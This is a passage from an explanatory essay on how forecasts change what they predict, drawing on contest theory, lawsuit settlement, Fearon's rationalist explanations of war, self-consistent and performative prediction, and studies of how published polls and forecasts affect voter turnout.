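Results from other sports are mixed. Drugov and Ryvkin list a negative effect in chess and positive effects in sprinting, track and field, and swimming, where athletes may go faster with somebody to chase. Playing alongside a star could also matter for reasons unrelated to effort. *How Dominant and Intimidating is Tiger Woods* (2008) found that golfers paired with Woods scored 0.46 strokes a round worse than normal and attributed this to intimidation. Babington and colleagues describe another study that used the tour's near-random pairings and found no such effect.

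These studies compare uneven contests with more even ones. They don't measure the effect of a forecast, because golfers already knew that Woods was the favourite. Tullock's model would predict the same low effort even if a player as good as Woods were in a field of unknowns and nobody had yet worked out who it was.

### Staying out, giving up and levelling up

A forecast is more likely to matter when people choose whether to compete at all. If entering the nine-to-one contest costs 5 and nobody knows who the strong player is, each player expects to gain 41 before the fee, so both enter. Once a forecaster identifies the strong player, the weak one expects to gain only 1, which is less than the fee, and doesn't enter. The strong player then wins unopposed, and total effort falls from 18 to almost nothing.

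Gross (2017), in *Performance feedback in competitive product development*, studied 4,294 online contests to design company logos and found that feedback from the client reduced participation but improved the designs people submitted afterwards. Unlike a forecast, this feedback also helps designers see what to fix.

People who have already entered can still quit. Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, studied a contest in which two players bid for a prize in two stages, the higher total wins and both pay what they bid. In theory, if the first bids differ by 30% of the prize's value, each player should have a 30% chance of bidding nothing more. But total bids over both stages should on average equal the value of the prize, whatever the players learn between the stages.

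Goel and colleagues ran the contest in a laboratory under four rules. These ranged from revealing the exact first bids to revealing only who was ahead or whether each bid had passed a threshold. Players bid more than the theory predicted, but by similar amounts under every rule. Larger gaps between players discouraged them, though less than predicted, and players who had already spent more tended to keep spending.

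Organisers can respond to a predictable result by making the contest more even. Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, mention golf handicaps and the extra weight that favourites carry in horse racing. Such rules may also please spectators who like a close contest. In the nine-to-one example, counting the weaker player's effort nine times makes the contest even again, and both players go back to spending 25.

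The organiser has to know which player is weaker, and a good forecast can help with that. If the bonus went to the stronger player by mistake, the contest would become 81 to one and each side's effort would be about 1.2. With a forecast that is right 90% of the time, average effort would be 22.6 each, two and a half times what it was without the bonus, but the better player would win only about half the time.

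### Settling out of court

A sports league wants its players to try hard, but in a lawsuit or a war both sides would rather avoid most of the effort. Tullock had such conflicts in mind, and Sorokin and Matros quote his remark that the setting had "much resemblance to a court trial". Unlike the finalists, the parties to a lawsuit can settle.

Suppose a plaintiff claims 100, a trial would cost each side 20, and each side pays its own costs, as is usual in the United States. The plaintiff sees an 80% chance of winning, so a trial is worth 80 − 20 = 60 to them and they won't settle for less. The defendant thinks the plaintiff has only a 30% chance, so they expect to lose 30 + 20 = 50 at trial and won't pay more than that to settle. No settlement is acceptable to both, so they go to court.

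Suppose a plaintiff sues for 100 and a trial would cost each side 20. If both sides believe an AI forecaster that gives the plaintiff a 55% chance of winning, the plaintiff will accept anything above 35 and the defendant will pay anything up to 75. The range is 40 wide because settling saves the 40 that the two sides would spend on a trial.

A shared forecast of 95% gives a range of 75 to 115, which is just as wide, so the two sides don't need a confident forecast to settle. They don't need to agree exactly either. With these figures, they can settle whenever the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by less than 40 percentage points. An AI forecaster could therefore prevent trials even if it could rarely predict the winner with confidence.

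A private forecast can make settlement less likely, as the legal economist Lucian Bebchuk showed in 1984 with a model of one-sided information. Suppose both sides start out giving the plaintiff a 55% chance of winning. The defendant then privately asks an AI forecaster, which is equally likely to answer 80% or 30%. The plaintiff knows that the defendant has asked, but not the answer, and can make one final demand.

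Suppose a plaintiff who wins at trial receives 100, and a trial costs each side 20. Only the defendant sees a forecast of the plaintiff's chance of winning, which is equally likely to be 80% or 30%. A defendant who sees 80% will pay up to 100 to settle, and one who sees 30% will pay up to 50. If the plaintiff demands 50, both accept. If the plaintiff demands 100, half of the defendants pay and the rest go to trial, where the plaintiff can expect 30 − 20 = 10. Demanding 100 brings in 55 on average, so a plaintiff who doesn't mind risk will do that. Half of the cases then go to trial, though they would have settled if the defendant had not seen the forecast. They would also all settle if the defendant had to disclose it.

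Two sides with the same information may still fail to settle. In an experiment that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published in 1995, pairs of people read identical documents about a road accident and tried to negotiate a settlement. Of the pairs who learned which side they were on before reading, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned it afterwards. Lawyers who see a forecast only after building their case may likewise be sure that their client is an exception to it.

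### Predicting judges

Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman (2017) built a statistical model that predicted the outcomes of about 28,000 United States Supreme Court cases from 1816 to 2015, using only information available before each decision. The model was right 70% of the time. In modern times the Court has overturned most of the rulings it reviews, and over the past century the model was only about five percentage points more accurate than a simple rule based on that tendency.

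Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues (2016) reported 79% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 584 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. But their program read the Court's account of the facts, which is part of the published judgment, so litigants can't see it beforehand. Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling (2020) averaged 75% on cases from the same court. When they trained their program on older cases and tested it on later ones, as a litigant would have to, accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. They reached 65% using only the judges' surnames.

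All of these studies came before today's language models, which can read every filing in a case, so current systems probably do better. However, George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people settle the clear cases and take the close ones to trial. If forecasts improve and more parties settle because they trust the same one, the remaining trials should be harder to predict, and forecasters will have fewer new rulings to learn from.

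France's justice reform of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional conduct, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. The law doesn't stop a company from predicting a case from its facts. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, explaining that profiles of judges could expose them to pressure and lead litigants to choose their court strategically.

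The second worry is consistent with the arithmetic of settlement. Suppose a plaintiff can choose between a judge who would give a 70% chance of winning and one who would give 40%. Choosing the first moves the settlement range from 35–75, the range with a randomly drawn judge, to 50–90. The plaintiff gains about 15 at the defendant's expense, and neither side saves any costs. Like the private forecast in Hirshleifer's corn market, the profile benefits whoever holds it but has no value to the two sides combined.

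However, if some judges really are twice as likely as others to rule for a plaintiff, people outside the courts have an interest in knowing it, and the French ban on names makes it a crime to show how individual judges differ.

### Wars that a forecast could prevent, and wars it couldn't

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when fighting destroys things that both want. Suppose, using the same figures as in the lawsuit, that two countries dispute territory worth 100, war would cost each of them 20, and country A would win with a probability of 55%. A can expect 35 from a war and B can expect 25, so both would rather accept any division that gives A between 35 and 75 than fight. To explain a war, we have to explain why the countries didn't agree on one of those divisions.

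States sometimes fight instead of settling because they disagree about their relative strength. If A thinks it would win 80% of the time and B thinks A would win 30% of the time, no division satisfies both. Fearon observed that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement suggests that each side knows something the other doesn't. They can't settle it by talking, because each gains by exaggerating its strength, and proving that strength may mean revealing a secret weapon or a plan of attack. A forecast that both sides trusted would remove this cause of war, but an army might refuse to show a forecaster its plans, or keep them unpredictable on purpose.

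Even if two countries agree on their relative strength, each is still unsure how much the other minds the costs of war. Suppose both accept the 55%, but only B knows whether war would cost it 20 or 5. B would concede up to 75 if its cost is 20, and up to 60 if it is 5. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B's cost is 20, demanding 75 gives A an average of 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 35 = 67, while demanding 60 gives it 60. A therefore demands 75, and there is a 20% chance of war. To prevent this, a forecaster would have to predict B's resolve as well as its military strength.

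Fearon's other main cause of war is a promise that nobody can enforce. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but B is growing, and next year A's chance will be 20%. A war now is worth 70 − 20 = 50 to A, where the 20 subtracted is what each side loses by fighting. It would be worth only 10 to B, so B would gladly promise to leave A with 60 for ever. But next year B could expect 80 − 20 = 60 from a war, so it would let A keep no more than 40. A expects this and attacks now, unless the territory yields enough in the meantime to make waiting worthwhile.

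Both countries agree on every number in this example, so a shared forecast can't prevent the war. The forecast could even cause the war, because A would have had no reason to attack this year if nobody had foreseen B's growth. A forecaster that reliably predicted the balance of power ten years ahead would give declining countries more warning, and some of them might attack while they were still strong.

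A first-strike advantage causes the same problem. If whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time, a surprise attack is worth 55 to either country. Together they would need 110 to keep the peace, but there is only 100 to divide. Each would be better off if neither attacked, but neither can trust the other to wait. Fearon thought prizes that can't be divided, such as a throne, were a less important cause, because the side that gives way can usually be compensated in some other way.

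Outside help can work where a forecast can't, for example a buffer zone that makes surprise attacks harder, or a third country that both sides believe would punish a broken promise. A plaintiff and a defendant can settle on a forecast alone because they already have a court that can enforce their agreement. If the defendant agrees to pay 55 and doesn't, the plaintiff can go back to the judge.

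## Can a published forecast stay true once people react to it?

People who read a forecast may change their plans, and the change can make the forecast wrong. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

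Morgenstern illustrated the problem with a chase from the Sherlock Holmes stories. Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent. Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, has seen him leave and can follow in a special train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. Each man must choose a station without knowing the other's choice, and if they choose the same one, Holmes dies. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, he will go there too, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work this out and stop at Canterbury, so Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. If both men read a forecast naming Holmes's station, Moriarty will go there and Holmes will choose the other one, so the forecast will be wrong.

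Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann solved the puzzle in their 1944 book on game theory. They gave each outcome a number of points, which Moriarty wants to raise and Holmes wants to lower. Carter (1988) sets them out in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*:

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

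Suppose Holmes goes to Dover with probability h. Moriarty can expect 100h points from Dover and 100 − 150h from Canterbury, and will pick whichever is larger. Holmes does best to make them equal by setting h to 0.4. By the same reasoning, Moriarty does best to go to Dover 60% of the time. Holmes then has a 48% chance of being killed, a 16% chance of reaching the Continent and a 36% chance of slipping away at Canterbury.

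So the best play is random, and even a forecaster who understood both men's strategies perfectly could give only the odds. Publishing those odds would not hurt Holmes, because Moriarty expects 40 points from either station even if he knows that Holmes has a 60% chance of getting off at Canterbury. A forecaster could help Moriarty only by predicting how Holmes's dice will land. Real fugitives rarely use dice, though, and a forecaster who noticed a habit in Holmes's choices and told only Moriarty could gain him up to 60 extra points.

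Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that Holmes was "as good as 48% dead" when his train left London. Carter objects that Holmes will end the day either alive or dead, and that the 48% describes only his chances beforehand. In Conan Doyle's story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go past. Each man made his likelier choice, but the chance that both would do so was only 36%.

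### Allowing for the reaction

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) argued against the claim that a published forecast must defeat itself. Their forecaster works out how people will react, then publishes the number that will be right after they have reacted, which is called a self-consistent forecast. Herbert Simon made the same argument about elections in the same year.

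Suppose that voters who have seen no forecast expect a close race, and that a candidate would then get 60% of the vote. Once a forecast puts her ahead, some of her supporters stay at home, and each point that the forecast gives her above 50% costs her 0.3 points. If the published share is x, the actual share is

f(x) = 0.60 − 0.3(x − 0.5) = 0.75 − 0.3x.

Suppose that when a pollster publishes a forecast of x, people's reactions make the actual result 0.75 − 0.3x. If she publishes 60%, the result will be 57%, and if she publishes 57%, it will be 57.9%. Her forecast will be correct only if x = 0.75 − 0.3x, which gives x = 0.75/1.3, or about 57.7%.

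Voters may also move towards whoever is ahead, as Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*. If a candidate would get 60% of the vote without a published forecast, and each point the forecast gives her above 50% gains her 0.3 points, then a forecast of 64.3% would match the result, because publishing it would add 4.3 points to her share.

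The proof that such a number exists assumes only that the reaction f is continuous, meaning that it never jumps. A share can't be below 0 or above 1, so f(x) − x is at least zero when x is 0 and at most zero when x is 1. Because f(x) − x is also continuous, it must equal zero for some x from 0 to 1, and a forecast of that x is correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a square. Any line drawn from its left edge to its right edge must touch the diagonal, unless the pencil leaves the paper or the square. With several candidates, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the idea to more dimensions.

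### What the theorem leaves open

If people's reactions to a forecast are not continuous, there may be no correct forecast. For example, suppose a stubborn fan stays at home if a forecaster predicts he will go to the final, and goes if the forecaster predicts he won't.

A forecast can sometimes stay true if it is published as a probability. If a forecast that the fan will go to the match with probability p gives him a 1 − p chance of going, a forecast of 50% is correct. But if he always stays at home when the forecast is 50% or more and always goes when it is lower, no probability is correct. His chance of going is zero after a forecast of 50% and 100% after a forecast of 49%.

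The cosmologist John D. Barrow objected in a 1998 letter that Brouwer's theorem can't apply to choices, because they are discrete. That is right for one fan and a yes-or-no forecast. It matters much less in a large electorate, where one person's change of mind barely moves the share. If a thousand people vote in the pollster's election, the calculation gives the candidate 576.9 votes, and the forecast is wrong by a fraction of a vote. The problem returns if a large group reacts at the same threshold, as when thousands of supporters stay at home once a forecast passes 90%.

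There can also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose that if a forecaster publicly predicts that a share x of a bank's customers will withdraw their money, a share 3x² − 2x³ will do so. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would then all be correct. The bank would fail after a forecast of 100% but survive after a forecast of 0%. A forecaster judged only on accuracy would have no reason to publish 0% rather than 100%.

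The proof also doesn't help anyone find the right number. The pollster could solve the equation only because we supplied the 0.3. In practice, the pollster would have to estimate how voters react to forecasts that nobody has published yet. Grunberg and Modigliani acknowledged this limit in a passage reprinted in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* by Rochberg (1967). They write that a correct public forecast is possible if a correct private one is possible, but that they have not shown whether a correct private one is possible.

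People's reaction to a forecast also depends on who publishes it. Rochberg imagines a basketball team that the bookmakers expect to lose by 8 points. Its coach predicts a win by 5. The players know that coaches exaggerate, so they subtract 5 to 10 points and expect to lose narrowly. If the coach says nothing, they may take the silence as pessimism and expect to lose by 15 or more. Until a new AI forecaster has a record that anyone can check, it would have to guess how much people will believe it.

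It is even harder for a published forecast to stay true in a market. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy and found that, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

### When policy follows the forecast

Share prices are public forecasts too, and officials react to them. In 2010 Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott analysed what happens when a regulator uses a bank's share price to decide whether the bank needs help.

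Suppose a bank's shares are worth 40 if it is weak and 70 if it is strong, and a rescue adds 30 to either. Traders know which kind of bank it is, but the regulator sees only the price and wants to rescue only weak banks. If traders expect a rescue, they will pay 70 for a weak bank, the same as for a strong one, and the price hides the need for the rescue. The regulator can't solve this by choosing a different rule:

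- If the regulator leaves banks priced at 70 alone, a weak bank is worth only 40. At a price of 40 the regulator would rescue it, which would make it worth 70.
- If the regulator rescues banks priced at 70, a strong bank is worth 100, so 70 is the wrong price for it.

If a regulator uses market prices to decide which banks to rescue, and rescues only weak ones, no price for a weak bank can be correct. A low price prompts a rescue, which makes the bank worth more than that price, while a high price leaves the bank without a rescue and worth less than that price. As traders get better at predicting the regulator, the regulator can learn less from their prices.

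Bond and colleagues found that market prices are more useful to the regulator when it has information of its own. If inspectors can estimate to within 10 points what the bank would be worth without a rescue, the regulator can tell whether a price of 70 belongs to a strong bank or to a weak one that traders expect it to save. A prediction market could also help, because a contract that pays $1 if the regulator steps in would trade near $1 for the weak bank and near zero for the strong one, even though both banks' shares trade at 70.

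Central banks face a similar problem if they set interest rates using other people's inflation forecasts, because those forecasts depend on what the central bank will do. Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford studied this in 1997. Suppose the target is 2%, and forecasters can see that a shock is about to add one percentage point to inflation, but the central bank can't. For each point that forecast inflation is above the target, the bank raises interest rates enough to lower inflation by k points. Forecasters allow for this, so the gap g between their forecast and the target satisfies g = 1 − kg, which gives g = 1/(1 + k). If k is 1, they forecast 2.5%, and if k is 9, 2.1%.

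As a central bank responds more strongly to private inflation forecasts, inflation gets closer to its target and the forecasts reveal less about shocks to the economy. To hit a 2% target exactly, the bank would have to raise rates for an upward shock and cut them for a downward one, even though the forecast would be 2% in both cases. It can't do that if the forecast is its only information. Bernanke and Woodford showed that strict targeting of forecasts typically leaves no equilibrium, and that looser forecast-based rules are prone to multiple equilibria. They concluded that a central bank can learn from private forecasts but still needs its own model of the economy.

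A forecaster can avoid some of these traps by giving a separate forecast for each possible response. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use the example of Covid-19. Suppose cases will surge unless the government imposes social distancing, which it does whenever the forecast chance of a surge is above 50%. If distancing always works, any single forecast will be wrong. But the forecaster can predict a surge without distancing and no surge with it, and both predictions stay correct whatever the government does. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar when it projects temperatures for several emissions scenarios.

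A conditional forecast stays true if it affects the outcome only through the response it conditions on. For example, a prediction for "no distancing" can be wrong if the forecast also frightens people into washing their hands more. AI systems did worse on conditional questions in the test that Alexander described.

Honesty in conditional forecasts is hard to reward because only the forecast for the action actually taken gets tested. Suppose the chance of a surge is really 30% with distancing and 99% without. A forecaster who publishes these numbers persuades the government to adopt distancing, and has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 (lower is better). A dishonest forecaster publishes 100% with distancing and 99% without. The government sees no point in distancing, so the false number is never tested. The surge almost certainly comes, and the dishonest forecaster's expected score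 is about 0.01.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't in general reward the correct forecast when forecasts change outcomes. The expected Brier score includes the term q(1 − q), where q is the true chance of the outcome, so a forecaster who can influence q can improve the score by making the outcome more certain. One of their remedies is to score only the gap between the forecast p and q. With two independent outcomes under the same forecast, the product of the two errors averages (p − q)². Both forecasters in the example would then get a perfect score, so lying would no longer give an advantage. But this method needs repeated cases, and a government faces most decisions only once.

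### Models that learn from their own effects

Computer scientists call a forecast performative if it changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant has a high risk of default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

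Companies usually deal with such effects by retraining their models on new data, and the paper asks where this leads. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when a company uses model θ, and let ℓ be the model's error on one case. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = argmin over θ of the expected value of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ*).

Once θ* is in use, no other available model would fit the resulting data better, so retraining returns the same model. A self-consistent forecast is the simplest case of such a model.

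A stable model can have a larger error than an unstable one. Suppose a video site shows a clip more prominently if it predicts that people will watch it, so that a predicted chance p leads to an actual chance of 0.5 + 0.2p. The stable forecast is 62.5%, which is exactly right and has an expected Brier score of 0.2344. A forecast of 66.7% is too high, since only 63.3% of people then watch, but its score is slightly better, at 0.2333, because it makes viewers' choices more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data they generate never contradict them.

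Retraining reaches a stable model if people react weakly enough. For a pollster, retraining means publishing each result as the next forecast. The second electorate in the table reacts four times as strongly as the first, so f(x) = 1.2 − 1.2x.

| Round | Each point costs 0.3 points | Each point costs 1.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 57% | 48% |
| Third | 57.9% | 62.4% |
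| Fourth | 57.6% | 45.1% |
| Fifth | 57.7% | 65.9% |

In the middle column, the error shrinks to 30% of its previous size each round. In the last column, it grows by 20% each round, even though a correct forecast of 54.5% exists.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version with three measures. The sensitivity ε is how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit. For the error function, γ is how sharply it curves upward around its lowest point, and β is how fast its slope can change as the data or the model change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, and each round leaves at most a fraction εβ/γ of the remaining distance to that model. For squared error on a single number, β and γ are equal, so a one-point change in the forecast must move the outcome by less than one point. If ε is not below γ/β, or if the error function has no positive γ or finite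 β, retraining can cycle forever. For the stubborn fan with a sharp threshold, it would produce forecasts of 100%, 0%, 100%, 0% and so on.

The condition often fails in practice because recommendations can strongly affect what people watch. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that two rounds of retraining can be enough to find the stable forecast even when further rounds would diverge. In the last column of the table, the forecast first falls by 12 points and then rises by 14.4. The ratio of the two changes, −1.2, is the strength of the reaction, and the pollster can use it to calculate that the correct forecast is 54.5%. The method assumes that the reaction is linear and stays the same between rounds. An election gives the pollster only one result to learn from, and voters' mood may shift before the next.

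Hardt also shows how to keep a model's predictions from growing without limit when people follow them. Suppose a video would hold viewers for 10 minutes on its own, and each minute of predicted watching adds 1.5 minutes of actual watching. Plain retraining raises the prediction every time. If the training penalises large predictions enough to cut each one to a third of the value that best fits the data, the prediction settles at 6.7 minutes, far below the 20 minutes that people then watch. But the prediction for a video that would hold viewers twice as long on its own settles at 13.3 minutes, so the model still ranks the two correctly. That is enough for a recommendation system, but not for anyone who needs an accurate number. Trading systems that retrain on prices they have helped to move, like those in Shimao's simulations, could settle on wrong numbers in a similar way.

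These results assume that people react smoothly. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) drops this assumption and lets the forecaster choose at random between forecasts. For the fan with a sharp threshold, the forecaster could toss a coin between 49.9% and 50%. The fan goes to the match when he reads 49.9% and stays home when he reads 50%. Over many matches he goes half the time, so the forecasts are well calibrated by any test that treats 49.9% and 50% as the same forecast. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts this way, however abruptly people react, as long as the forecast affects only the outcome and not the facts it is based on. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases.

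Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. In Perdomo's example, the true chance is always one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. The calibrated forecaster publishes roughly 50% every time and has a Brier score of 0.25, about the worst any fixed forecast gets. Someone who publishes 0% gets a true chance of 1% and a score of 0.01, because people do almost exactly what the forecast implies. Publishing 100% would score just as well.

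A forecaster can also misjudge the reaction by testing it on the wrong people. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn from a sample, such as an app's current users, and then make predictions for everybody. In the worst case, the sample behaves as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. An AI firm might find that its subscribers act as it forecasts, then publish its next forecast to the whole country and set off a reaction it had not seen in its data.

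## What do confident forecasts do to elections?

The pollster's equation was based on the assumption that a candidate's supporters are more likely to stay at home when a forecast puts her ahead. One reason to expect this is that a single vote changes the result only if the other votes tie, and a confident forecast makes a tie look very unlikely. But a more precise forecast can also show that a race is closer than people thought, which might lead more of them to vote.

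### The chance that one vote decides

Suppose a million people will vote, and a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Her share can change only in steps of a millionth. The chance that it lands exactly on 50% is therefore about the height of the forecast's bell curve at 50%, divided by a million:

P ≈ φ(d/σ) / (σN),

where N is the number of voters, σ is the standard error, d is the distance between the expected share and 50%, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Here d and σ are both 0.02 and φ(1) is 0.242, so P is 0.242/(0.02 × 1,000,000), or about 1 in 83,000.

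| Standard error | Chance that one vote decides, expected share 50% | Chance that one vote decides, expected share 52% | Leader's chance of winning at 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 114,000 | 69% |
| 2 points | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 83,000 | 84% |
| 1 point | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 185,000 | 98% |
| 0.5 points | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 37 million | 99.997% |

When the forecast is a tie, making it more precise raises the chance that a single vote will decide the election. When a candidate's expected share is 52%, that chance is highest at a standard error of 2 points, the same as the distance from a tie. Making the forecast more precise than that lowers the chance, eventually to almost zero.

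A sharper forecast doesn't change the average chance that one vote decides an election. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points, which gives each vote a 1 in 83,000 chance of deciding the result. The forecaster then does more research, which cuts the standard error to 0.5 points and will probably move the expected share. About three times in four, a vote will be less likely to decide the result than before. The rest of the time it will be more likely, by a factor of up to 6.6. Averaged over all the forecasts the research could produce, the chance is still 1 in 83,000. As in Tullock's contests, the sharper forecast shifts the incentive to vote from clear races to close ones.

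How much a confident forecast affects turnout depends on why people vote. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) uses a formula that William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published in 1968. A person votes if P × B + D > C, where P is the chance of deciding the election, B is what their preferred result is worth to them, D is the satisfaction of doing a civic duty and C is the cost of voting. If voting takes $10 worth of time and P is 1 in 83,000, then without D, B would have to exceed $830,000 for the person to vote. Most voters must therefore have another reason, such as duty, which doesn't depend on the forecast.

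Some voters may also care about how the result affects other people. If the better candidate is worth $10 to each of a million people, B is $10 million, and a vote is worth about $120 when its chance of deciding the election is 1 in 83,000, but only 27 cents when the chance is 1 in 37 million. Such voters should respond strongly to a good forecast.

### What voters do when they learn the odds

Westwood and colleagues first tested how people read forecasts. They showed 4,151 Americans an invented Senate race in which one candidate shared their views. Some saw the candidate's expected vote share, some the matching chance of winning, and some both. People who read that their candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5%. Those who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning, which is the same forecast, expected a vote share of 64.6%. About 9% of those who saw only the chance of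 winning seem to have mistaken it for the vote share.

In the second experiment, 1,171 people played five rounds of a voting game. Each player joined one of two teams, won $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost, and could pay $1 to vote. Before deciding, they saw a randomly chosen vote share and chance of winning. Voting was 3.4 percentage points lower than in an even race when the chance of winning was 20 points away from 50%, and 6.9 points lower when it was 40 points away. The vote share had no detectable effect, but the test was weak. The shares shown ranged only from 40% to 60%, and their estimated effect per point was not much smaller than that of the chance of winning.

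Leaving duty aside, the formula implies that a player should have paid the $1 to vote only if their vote had at least a one-in-four chance of deciding the game. The actual chance was always tiny, but many players voted anyway, and fewer did so when the result looked settled. They were therefore probably reacting to a general sense of whether voting mattered.

Until a reform ended the practice, people in some French overseas territories voted after exit polls from the mainland had already revealed the result, which was close to having a perfect forecast. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, estimate that knowing the exit polls cut turnout by about 11 percentage points. An ordinary forecast leaves more doubt, so its effect should usually be smaller.

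A similar leak happened on the mainland in the second round of the 2017 presidential election, when Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls before French polling stations had closed. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* puts the drop in turnout at 3 to 4 points. Many people had already voted by then, and earlier polls had shown Emmanuel Macron far ahead, so the exit polls removed less doubt about the result.

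Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, studied how ordinary polls affected turnout in Swiss referendums. Geneva records how many postal ballots arrive each day, and Swiss public television usually releases its last poll 11 days before a referendum. Across 52 voting days, turnout before the poll came out followed the same path whether or not the poll would show a close race. When the poll put the losing side's share one standard deviation (7.65 points) nearer to 50%, turnout was about 0.4 percentage points higher on each of the next three days. There is weaker evidence that total turnout was still higher by voting day.

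The Swiss polls can't have worked mainly by changing the chance that one vote decides the result. The losing side averaged 38%. If two million people vote and the poll's standard error is 5 points, one vote has about a 1 in 4.5 million chance of deciding the result. A poll 7.65 points closer raises this to roughly 1 in 370,000, which is still too small to make a purely self-interested person vote. People may find a close vote more worth joining, or hear more about it. Bursztyn and colleagues found that close polls raised turnout more in cantons whose newspapers covered them more.

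In the United States, telling individual voters how close a race was had much less effect. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment during the 2010 elections for state governors. The researchers asked people how close they thought the race was, showed them a poll that made it look either close or not, and asked again. The polls moved people's estimates in the expected direction but did not change whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little relationship between polls and turnout.

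Several things could explain the disagreement:

- **Other news.** Everyone in an experiment also reads the papers. By election day, people in the two groups may have held much the same beliefs about the race, whatever the researchers had told them. Gerber and colleagues say that their conclusion depends on how far their polls really moved beliefs.
- **Reach.** A Swiss poll reaches everybody at once, so people can talk about it and newspapers can write about it. A message to one voter sets off none of this.
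- **Strength.** The French exit polls all but settled the question, while a poll of a governor's race leaves plenty of doubt.
- **Effort.** In Geneva, voting means posting an envelope with the postage already paid. A small change in interest might be enough for that but not for a trip to a polling station.

The American results are also mixed. In *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) found that messages meant to make a race seem closer raised turnout. They object that some earlier experiments compared a message about closeness with a message about something else, so the wording could have caused any difference.

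A confident public forecast probably lowers turnout a little, but the drop can reach about ten percentage points when publishing the forecast nearly amounts to announcing the result. The evidence for small effects is stronger for forecasts that reach everyone, as those from an AI with millions of users would.

### Backing the winner or the underdog

A fall in turnout changes the result only if it is larger on one side. If a candidate leads by 52% to 48% and only her supporters react to the forecast, 7.7% of them would have to stay at home for her to lose. In a closer race, far fewer would be enough. Hillary Clinton lost Wisconsin by 0.8 points in 2016, and would have won it if her supporters had cast 2% more votes.

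Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts may have hurt Clinton by lowering turnout among her supporters, but in their own game they found no sign that leading and trailing teams reacted differently. They base the suggestion on evidence that forecasting websites had mostly left-leaning audiences and that more than 30% of Democrats expected a comfortable win. In surveys going back to 1952, people who expected one candidate to win easily were about 2.5% less likely to vote. That is a correlation, though, and people who are less interested in politics may be more likely both to stay at home and to misjudge a race.

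In Switzerland, the trailing side gained after closer polls. Turnout rose most in municipalities that leaned towards that side, and its share of the vote rose there too. Morton and colleagues found the opposite in the French territories, where exit polls led more people to vote for the expected winner. Bursztyn and colleagues also list a laboratory experiment and a South African field experiment in which the leading side gained.

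These findings can all be true, because supporters of the trailing side learn from a close poll that they still have a chance and from an exit poll that they have none. Simon proved that a forecast can stay accurate after voters react to it, but to publish one, a forecaster would have to know before the vote which reaction to expect.

### Campaigns, donors and candidates

Campaigns can do the same arithmetic with money. Suppose $100 buys one extra vote in either of two states with a million voters each. Polls put a party at 50% in one state and 52% in the other. With a standard error of 2 points, the money is 1.6 times as likely to decide the result in the tied state. With a standard error of 0.5 points, it is about 3,000 times as likely. If both parties trusted such a forecast, they would spend almost nothing in the second state, and voters there would hear little from either side.

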